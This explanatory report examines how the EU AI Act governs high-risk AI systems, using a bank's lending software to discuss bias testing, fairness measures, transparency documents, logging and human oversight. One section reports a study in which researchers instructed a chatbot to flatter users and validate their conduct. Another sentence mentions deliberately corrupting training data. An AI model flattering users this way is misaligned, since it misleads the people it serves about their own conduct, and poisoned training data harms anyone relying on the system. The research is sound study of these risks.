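Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software and compliance staff at a bank to examine this arrangement. In their scenario, a recruitment system uses someone else's model, without further training, to extract information from CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer has much of the evidence it needs. Commercial secrecy hides the workings of closed models, and even open-source models can be hard to understand.

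The law now deals with this partly through contracts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires the supplier and the provider to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply fully. Breaches can lead to fines. The rules leave a gap when a company turns a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one. The original provider must normally hand over documentation and disclose known limitations, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should change its system in this way.

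A contract also cannot produce records that nobody kept. Model developers must publish a summary of their training content, but a recruiter could not tell from it how well the data represent, say, nurses who trained abroad. The provider can still test the finished system, for instance by submitting the same CV under different names. This can reveal unequal treatment but not its cause. If the test CVs were ever on the web, the model may have learned from them, and the provider has no sure way to find out.

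Anyone who deliberately corrupts training data may also need to change so few examples that ordinary sampling misses them.

### Testing for bias without sensitive data

The loan system's provider could look for ethnic bias by comparing error rates across ethnic groups, but it usually does not know applicants' ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out, so the provider can more easily compare error rates between men and women.

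Keeping ethnicity out of the model does not prevent the bias. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a "gender-blind" algorithm that inferred gender from other details. It mistook men with long hair for women and treated them worse, and it mistook women with short hair for men and treated them better.

One workaround is to use a related fact, such as where people live. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 20 percent of creditworthy applicants from a minority and 10 percent of everyone else. The provider compares districts where half the applicants belong to the minority with districts where 5 percent do. If each group's error rate is the same in every district, the provider will find a wrongful refusal rate of 15 percent in the first set of districts and 10.5 percent in the second. The measured gap is then 4.5 percentage points, although the gap between the two groups is 10.

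The Dutch audit used a tool that checks for bias without demographic data. With such a tool, the bank might find that its system does badly for young applicants with several short jobs. Someone would still have to work out whether that pattern matters and whether it coincides with an ethnic group.

### The conditions for using sensitive data

When the Commission proposed the AI Act, the GDPR had no specific EU-wide exemption for detecting bias. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft created one, but only for providers of high-risk systems. It became Article 10(5), which allowed them to use special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider had to meet all six of these conditions:

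- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- (b) The provider limited reuse of the data by technical means and used state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) It controlled and documented access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality could see the data.
- (d) No other party received the data or had access to them.
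- (e) The provider deleted the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period ended, whichever came first.
- (f) Its records explained why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

Several of these conditions are awkward in practice. To show that synthetic data would miss a bias, the provider would probably need to know how large the bias was, which is what it wanted the real data to measure. Read literally, condition (d) might stop an independent auditor from seeing the data. Condition (e) fits badly with drift. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) points out that developers retrain many models continuously after launch. A provider that deleted its ethnicity data after fixing one version would have to collect them again to check the next.

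The European standards committee left Article 10(5) out of its work. Davenport said in June 2025 that this was because the paragraph was a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had neither earlier work to draw on nor the specific expertise. He asked in particular how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled".

Each provider therefore has to interpret the words for itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this could lead to inconsistent practice and weaker data protection, while a provider that misinterprets them could face a severe fine. A cautious company might well decide not to look for ethnic bias this way.

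### Who may use the data now

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The final regulation does this by replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which keeps the six conditions and also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of other systems. The bank can therefore test the loan system for ethnic bias itself, although condition (d) seems to prevent it from sending the raw data to the provider.

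The new article has been in force since 27 July 2026, well over a year before the high-risk requirements for credit scoring start to apply. Legislators timed it this way so that providers could find and correct bias before the deadline.

According to the regulation's recitals, a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and serious harm can come from systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

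The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but objected to the Commission's drafting. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepted that undetected bias could be a wider risk than using sensitive data to find it. But the proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for the others. It also gave no examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify using such data, and the word "may" left unclear whether the companies behind those systems had a duty to test for bias.

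The legislators accepted much of this. The final text restores the strict necessity standard for everyone, and the recital on permits and licences gives an example. It also makes clear that the wider permission creates no duty to test. The authorities had wanted to limit the permission for other systems to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". Article 4a omits those words but does require that the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

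A deployer that is allowed but not required to test for bias has a reason not to do so. If a bank tests for ethnic bias and finds it, a refused applicant could use the results as evidence in court.

### No agreed measure of fairness

Even with the right data, the provider has to choose what to compare. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, found that the Act sets no quantifiable measure of fairness, and argued that the ambiguity exposes companies to legal risk. There are several candidates, and they can conflict. In this example, the system approves the same share of good borrowers in two groups, and the same share of bad ones:

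| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Approved, would repay | 720 (90% of 800) | 450 (90% of 500) |
| Approved, would default | 40 (20% of 200) | 100 (20% of 500) |
| Share of applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved who repay | 95% | 82% |

The system satisfies equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, but not demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, or predictive parity, which requires that approved applicants be equally likely to repay. The bank could raise Group B's repayment rate to 95 percent by approving only 400 of its good borrowers and 22 applicants who would not repay. But it would then refuse 20 percent of the good borrowers in Group B and only 10 percent in Group A.

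More data would not remove the conflict between fairness measures. Arif Khan and colleagues cite proofs that when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect system cannot equalise both error rates and the repayment rate among approved applicants across those groups. They connect this to unequal life chances, since one measure rewards the qualifications people already have, while the other is meant to judge fairly how they will do.

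European standards do not yet settle which fairness measure to use. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) covers equalised odds, demographic parity and several other measures, but it is a technical report, not a standard. According to *Standardised bias?*, a 2024 document on treating unwanted bias is not a standard either.

The German standards body DIN lists a November 2026 draft of a bias standard, prEN 18283. It covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, whether the bias comes from data or from design choices. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Depending on the detailed requirements, this could let companies decide much of what counts as unwanted bias. For example, a bank that specified only equal error rates might not treat the gap between 76 and 55 percent as unwanted.

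Davenport's outline of an earlier version of the draft separated methods for reducing bias in data from methods for reducing the impact of that bias. The distinction is useful for loan records that accurately reflect past discrimination, because the provider could adjust how the system uses the records without falsifying them. Following the draft does not yet give a provider a presumption of conformity.

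### What a data quality record can support

Suppose the provider gives the bank a thorough record of the checks. It lists 99 percent completeness for the data, a label error rate of 5 percent and a system error rate for recent arrivals, with a margin of 1.9 points. If the bank trusts whoever did the checks, it can believe that the data closely matched its sources on the date of the check, and that the system made errors at roughly the listed rate on cases like those in the test.

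Data quality checks cannot show that late payment is a good measure of who can afford a loan, or that a lending system will perform as well after interest rates rise. If the product relies on a general-purpose model, the data quality record may cover none of the data the model was trained on. A provider's statement that it "tested for bias" means little unless it specifies the groups, the measure used and the source of the data on group membership.

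A poor record is easier to interpret. If the provider had only 50 test cases from some group, the bank knows that nobody has a precise estimate of how the system performs for applicants from that group, so it has good reason to have its loan officers check recommendations about them more closely.

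## What transparency duties tell overseers, auditors and the public

A bank needs to know which group its AI system was poorly tested on before it can ask its loan officers to take more care with applicants from that group. The system's provider has this information, and the AI Act requires it to share much of what it knows, in separate documents for different readers. The bank gets instructions for use, while authorities can see a technical file and logs. The applicant gets a notice and can ask for an explanation if the bank refuses her.

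The table gives an example of a useful entry for each document. In these examples, the bank also runs a chatbot for customers, and the provider uses another company's general-purpose model to read the payslips and accounts that applicants upload.

| Reader | Document | A useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| The bank and its officers | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Right in 95 percent of test cases for salaried applicants and 70 percent for the self-employed. Read the last two years' accounts before refusing a self-employed applicant. |
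| Auditors and authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Two analysts compared 400 repayment labels with payment records and found 20 wrong. Dated and signed report attached. |
| Auditors, authorities and the bank | Logs (Article 12) | 10:42, version 3.2 recommends refusal. 10:43, officer 12 opens the accounts. 10:51, officer 12 approves and notes a new contract. |
| Customers using the chatbot | AI disclosure and content marking (Article 50) | "You are chatting with an AI system." Its replies also carry a code that software can detect. |
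| Every applicant | Notice of use (Article 26) | Software will assess your application and recommend a decision to a loan officer. |
| An applicant the bank has refused | Explanation (Article 86) | The software recommended refusal, mainly because your income fell by 40 percent last year. An officer read your accounts and agreed. |
| The public | Summary of training content (Article 53) | The language model learned mainly from web pages collected up to March 2025. The main sites are listed below. |

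### Datasheets and model cards

Several of these documents resemble two voluntary formats that AI researchers proposed before the Act. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every data set come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. Its creators would record why they made the data set, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses it suits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the equivalent for trained models. A model card describes the intended uses and reports performance separately for different groups, so the loan system's 95 and 70 percent would appear side by side.

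The EU AI Act adopts the idea of datasheets by name. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation must contain, including "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The page does not mention model cards, but the instructions for use contain much of the same information.

ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard published in 2025, offers a shared vocabulary for the information that different readers may need about an AI system. Without one, a bank would struggle to compare two lending products if one provider reported "robustness" and the other "stability". Shared terms could help the bank notice what one provider has left out, but the bank would still have to judge whether an accuracy of, say, 70 percent is acceptable.

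### Instructions for the bank

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", though it is hard to be both concise and complete. They must cover the system's intended purpose, performance, limits and risks, as well as the human oversight measures and how to collect the logs. They must also describe any changes the provider planned in advance. An accuracy figure applies to a particular version, so a bank whose provider plans to retrain the model every quarter needs to know when the 70 percent figure goes out of date.

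Providers must include performance for specific groups in the instructions only "when appropriate". The rule for technical documentation is slightly firmer, because Annex IV lists accuracy for specific groups without that phrase, although it requires all its contents only "as applicable". This wording might let a provider report the 70 percent figure to the authorities and give the bank only the overall 90 percent. That would be hard to defend for the loan system, because the officer needs the group figure to use the output appropriately.

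Deployers such as the bank must also follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law.

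The bank still has to put this information in front of the officer in a form she can use, such as a message that appears whenever the applicant is self-employed. An officer with 40 files a day will not look up a table on page 60 of a manual. Experiments on human oversight can test whether such messages and explanations improve decisions.

### The technical file

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, the information they need to check that compliance. The bank and the applicant have no general right to see it.

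The technical documentation required by Annex IV must cover much more than the instructions for use. The provider must explain its main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. The provider must also include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Under the 2026 amendments, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" can use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

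The entry on what the system optimises for could be the most valuable in the file. The developers of the American health care software that underestimated Black patients' needs would have had to write that it predicted costs. An experienced auditor might then have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, though the file would not have contained the answer.

### What a log can prove

Logs are records that a system makes automatically while it runs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Article also lists the minimum information that logs must cover, including the identity of the people who verified each result. It has no such list for credit scoring,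 so the loan system's provider could decide not to log which officer handled an application.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide recommends logging inputs, outputs, times and any changes users make. From these logs, the bank could count how often each officer overrode the system and for which applicants.

Article 26 also requires the bank to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and banks must keep them with their other financial records. The loan model predicts default within two years, so if the bank deleted its logs after six months, it could not compare most recommendations with whether the borrowers defaulted.

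A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. An authority or the provider should be able to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks test only the software, so the loan system could pass them every day while the officers approved every recommendation without reading it. The draft's definition of an event might help, because it includes an expected change that does not happen. An officer's failure to open an applicant's accounts could be such an event, if the provider chose to record it.

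*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures in work shared between people and AI come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not capture. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, describes more exactly what is missing. In his account, a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene, only if it links those events to the relevant legal category and contains the relationship on which the answer depends.

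For the loan system, a log might show a recommendation at 10:42, an officer's click at 10:43 and a refusal letter at 10:44. To establish that the officer could have stopped the refusal, an auditor would also need to know that she had the authority and enough time to override the recommendation. The three entries would look the same if the bank let only more senior staff override the system, so making the log tamper-proof or adding thousands of similar entries would not help.

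Janssen's argument is nearly true by definition, since nobody can learn from a record what it doesn't contain. The open question is how often real logs lack the necessary information. He has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from progressively richer records, but he has not yet reported results. He accepts that a record could contain everything he asks for and still be false or incomplete. His criterion does not cover fairness, which depends on patterns across many decisions.

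### Disclosure and marking for the public

The duties in Article 50 cover a wider range of systems than the high-risk rules, and they have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is trying to recognise their emotions or sort them by biometric features. They must also add a visible disclosure to AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

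Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission published guidelines shortly before the duties began, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

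These rules do little for the loan applicant. The duty to disclose an interaction with AI covers the bank's chatbot but not the lending system that assesses her, because that system makes recommendations to an officer and never interacts with her. If the bank uses AI to write her refusal letter, the text may carry a mark that software can detect, but Article 50 does not seem to require a sentence telling her so. A mark also shows only where the text came from, so it would not help her judge whether the letter is accurate.

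Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring the bank to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. The notice need not include the system's accuracy. An applicant who receives it can ask more questions, or try another lender if there is one, but she has no more reason to trust or distrust the result.

### The right to an explanation

If the bank refuses her, the applicant also has a right under Article 86 to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The bank must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on her, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

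The consumer organisation BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. By that standard, telling a loan applicant "your profile did not meet our lending criteria" is useless, whereas she can check "your income fell by 40 percent last year" against her own accounts. If she finds that the software misread a tax form, she has grounds to challenge the decision.

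The bank gives the explanation but depends on the provider for the information behind it. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". If the provider supplies only a score, the bank can describe its own procedure accurately and still not know why the score was low.

It is also uncertain how often people will use the right in Article 86. It applies only where EU law does not already provide one, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that it may remain secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. When the applicant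 writes to the bank, she therefore cannot know which right she needs, because that depends on how the officers use the software. If they nearly always follow it, the GDPR may already entitle her to an explanation. If they exercise real judgement, she probably needs Article 86.

It is also unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay to December 2027 covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may not be delayed. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, and it is hard to see how anyone could rely on the right before those rules apply.

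Even a good explanation covers only one decision, so the applicant cannot tell from hers that the system is wrong for 30 percent of self-employed people. Finding that error rate requires comparing many decisions, and the Act gives the information needed to do so mainly to the provider, the bank and the authorities.

### What model developers publish

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the main types of source, including public data sets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, larger companies must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content they took from each.

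A newspaper can use such a list to find out whether a company trained a model on its articles, which is a large part of the summary's purpose. The list is much less useful to a company that builds a lending system on that model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much developers disclose about their models. Its December 2025 edition scored companies out of 100 on the information they disclosed about how they built their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

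The researchers had added new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, so part of the fall in scores may reflect a harder test. The scores also measure how much a company discloses rather than how good its model is, so a company could gain points by publishing that its model performs badly. But the low scores for training data matter to any provider that has to write a technical file for a system built on one of these models.

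### Labels and who issues them

Most people will not read a datasheet, so one proposal is to reduce the information to a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and others who work with AI. The interviewees saw prototype labels for two image recognition models. The labels were designed like the EU's energy labels for washing machines, with coloured grades for accuracy, robustness, speed and power use. The interviewees also saw a research paper, a model card, a blog article and other reports on one of the models.

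Interviewees liked how quickly they could take in the labels, but some misunderstood them. One thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely makes things up, when it referred to resistance to deliberately altered inputs. Several could not tell how the separate grades combined into an overall score. Loan applicants would presumably do worse than these interviewees, who work with AI.

Interviewees' trust in the label depended heavily on who issued it. Many wanted a central, official or independent authority, and one thought a university stamp would help. Yet they struggled to name a suitable body, and nearly half raised the possibility of bias, including bribery. Some preferred open tools that would let them repeat the measurements. One interviewee distinguished trust in AI from trust in a label, a distinction the label's designers could easily miss.

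The study by Fischer and colleagues is weak evidence about the public. They recruited through mailing lists and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in labels, and they had built the labels themselves. They also recorded what people said about trust but did not measure how their trust changed.

### A warning that people believed

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran a much larger test. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. This tendency to flatter and agree is known as sycophancy. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation, with one of three messages:

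- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same statement, plus a warning that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner, which resembles the disclosure required by Article 50, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's moral qualities, by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and in its performance, by 0.11. Participants who saw them also rated the chatbot as less objective and were less inclined to use it again.

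But compared with no label, neither banner reliably changed how convinced participants were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it has influenced them.

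The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The stronger banners reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in performance. Those changes were not statistically significant, but the margins of error included reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth looking for, so the experiment does not rule out a small benefit on this measure. There is more reason to doubt that the strongest warning makes people more willing to repair a relationship, because the largest plausible increase was 0.09, below that threshold.

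Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot. The warning banners were accurate, so lower trust was the right response, but the experiment cannot show whether the same banner would have lowered trust in an honest chatbot just as much.

A loan officer reading a recommendation about a stranger is in a different position from someone asking whether to apologise to a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that warnings reduce belief in false content when fact-checkers label it. Such a label identifies the specific claim to reject, which a general warning like "This system may make mistakes" does not do. "Check the accounts if the applicant is self-employed" is closer to the fact-checker's label because it specifies what to check and when.

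### Whether openness builds trust

Disclosure is an unreliable way to raise trust, because much of what there is to disclose is unflattering. But candour may itself be evidence that a provider can be trusted. Fischer and colleagues draw on signalling theory, the study of how people reveal qualities that others cannot observe, to suggest that a label can show a provider's intention to be open. A bank might reasonably trust the 95 percent figure more because the provider volunteered the 70 percent figure. However, the signal is easy to imitate, because a provider could admit a trivial weakness and not mention the self-employed.

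The volume of information is a more practical problem. Several people Fischer and colleagues interviewed suggested a simple label with a second page explaining the measures, or a version they could adjust to their own priorities. A layered label suits the loan system because the officer needs one sentence and the auditor needs the test report behind it. Adjustable grades are riskier because two banks that weighted speed and accuracy differently could see different grades for the same model, and each might mistake its own grade for the official one.

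Documents can also be useful when few people read them. An engineer who has to sign and date a test report has a reason to run the test properly, because an authority may one day ask for it. This works only if authorities do ask, and if the file contains what they need to judge the system. An authority could find the 70 percent figure in the technical file and make the provider fix the problem without the applicant hearing about it. The system would then deserve more of her trust, though her opinion of it would not have changed.

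## What effective human oversight requires

Suppose a loan officer's screen shows that the system is wrong for 30 percent of self-employed applicants. She then knows when to be suspicious, but to help any of those applicants she also has to identify the wrong recommendations, and the bank has to let her override them. The AI Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the system's provider, under Article 14, and the deployer, under Article 26.

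### What the provider must make possible

Under *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.
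- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The officer would need to know, for example, whether a risk score of 30 means that 30 percent of such borrowers default.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it ends in a safe state.

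The officer uses the power in (d) when she approves someone the system would have refused. The bank would need the power in (e) if the system suddenly started recommending refusal for everyone in one town. A safe state for a loan system presumably means that unfinished applications go to an officer instead of being refused by default.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, it might hide the system's recommendation until the officer has entered her own view, or advise the bank to limit how many files each officer handles. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. They are meant in particular for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so the provider should still test the system on self-employed applicants even if an officer will read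 the files.

The Act requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission promised separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that point (b) makes the Act the first EU legislation to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the duty falls on the provider, since research suggests that automation bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes, many of which the deployer controls. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning, but it can't change a bank's requirement that each officer clear 40 files a day.

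The duty is also limited to enabling awareness, and an officer can be fully aware of automation bias and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the bias would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have done. If the officer follows a recommendation to approve a loan and the borrower defaults, she may have relied too much on the system, or any careful officer might have approved it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. That could improve screen design, but the officer would still have the same 40 files to review.

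### What the deployer must supply

According to the European Commission's text of Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The Article does not define these words. For the loan system, competence might mean being able to read a small company's accounts, and training might cover the system's known weaknesses. Authority would mean that the officer can override a recommendation without a manager's permission, and support would have to include time for oversight.

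The bank is free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. That makes sense for a law that covers hospitals, employers and border posts as well as banks, but it means no rule sets a minimum time per file. An authority that thought 40 files a day was too many would have to argue that the bank had failed to provide "necessary support".

A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the bank's branch staff enter one month's income for people whose earnings vary through the year, the officer will be correcting errors that the bank caused.

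### Approving decisions and monitoring them

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" both for a manager who must approve every decision and for one who can step in but doesn't have to. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by asking what would happen without the person. A human has a constitutive role if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a corrective role if the process runs by itself but they can prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

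We can tell which role the officer has by considering what happens when she goes to lunch. Her role is constitutive if applications pile up until she returns, and at most corrective if the refusal letters go out anyway. The difference can be hard to see on a screen, since one version of the software might have an "approve" button and the other an "object" button with a ten-minute limit.

Corrective oversight can also happen at different times. Someone may set limits before the system starts, watch decisions as the system makes them, or review past decisions to improve later ones. Whether the person can still change a decision matters more than how much time has passed. A manager who reviews the week's refusals on Friday can help those applicants if the letters go out on Monday, but can help only future applicants if the letters have already gone.

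This distinction helps explain how Article 14 differs from Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers often take Article 22 to require a human in a constitutive role. Baum and Laux point out that someone who approves every output without thinking fills that role but provides no meaningful oversight. In their view, a person in a corrective role who is prepared and able to intervene may protect people better.

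The contrast between Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act is slightly overstated. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 allows some fully automated decisions, such as those a contract requires, but provides a corrective safeguard by letting the person affected ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 14 contains a constitutive safeguard for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

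The two laws also give companies different incentives. A bank can try to avoid the restriction in Article 22 by adding an officer to the process, which gives it a reason to add one who does very little. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores limits this tactic. Adding an officer does not help the bank avoid the AI Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

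The bank cannot decide without its loan officer, who is also supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Baum and Laux warn that these roles conflict, because someone whose job is to keep applications moving is part of the process she is meant to check. Where a second overseer for every file would cost too much, they suggest that someone independent review patterns across many decisions, and that the software show officers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

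### Oversight rules in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act as first passed, lists loan and employment assessments among the "high-impact" uses. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) compared that version with the EU's AI Act, and its summary of the Korean duties includes ensuring "human management and supervision", protecting users, and keeping records of what the company did.

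The government promulgated an amended version on 20 January 2026 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026), so the wording now in force may differ. Asia Business Daily reported that a November 2025 draft of the decree would have required companies to publish their main supervision measures, except for trade secrets. Publication would let outsiders compare the measures two banks say they use, but not how their officers work in practice.

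In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House budget office, applies to federal agencies, not private banks. It would cover an agency that used AI as a principal basis for deciding who gets a federal loan, whether or not a person also reviewed the decision. Agencies must train and assess the people who operate such systems and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also include a fail-safe where practicable and, when appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

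OMB accepts that a person cannot always approve an AI system's actions, such as when a safety mechanism must act at once to prevent harm. An agency using such a mechanism must still decide who is accountable for it and how to oversee it. Under the memorandum, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver because compliance would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations.

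### What an overseer needs

None of these laws explains in much detail what makes oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes that the overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, an adequate understanding of the situation, self-control, and suitable motives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) builds on this work but focuses more on the organisation around the overseer. Its measure of effective oversight is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

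Causal power includes permission to act and a practical way to do so. An officer may have full authority to override the system, but if accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a 20-minute form, she will probably override only the most obvious mistakes. The override also has to take effect in time. Changing a refusal to an approval does little for an applicant who has already lost the house she wanted to buy.

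Understanding requires more than access to information. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three parts, and an officer could fail at any of them. The applicant's accounts might be missing from the file, they might be on a screen she never opens, or she might read them and mistake a fall in profit for a sign of trouble when the applicant had bought a van. An explanation from the system could help with the third problem, but Gaube and colleagues caution that explanations do not guarantee understanding.

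The officer's understanding should also be partly independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with a patient-monitoring system for so long that its predictions have shaped her idea of what danger looks like. She may still override it, but she is no longer a fully independent check on it. A loan officer who had never judged an application without a risk score could be in the same position. Gaube and colleagues raise the related concern that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and gradually lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI.

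Self-control is the overseer's ability to direct her attention and act on her own judgement. It depends partly on character, but the design of the job can undermine it in almost anyone. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. If the system is right 92 percent of the time, an officer will on average see more than 11 correct recommendations for every wrong one, and the wrong ones will not be marked.

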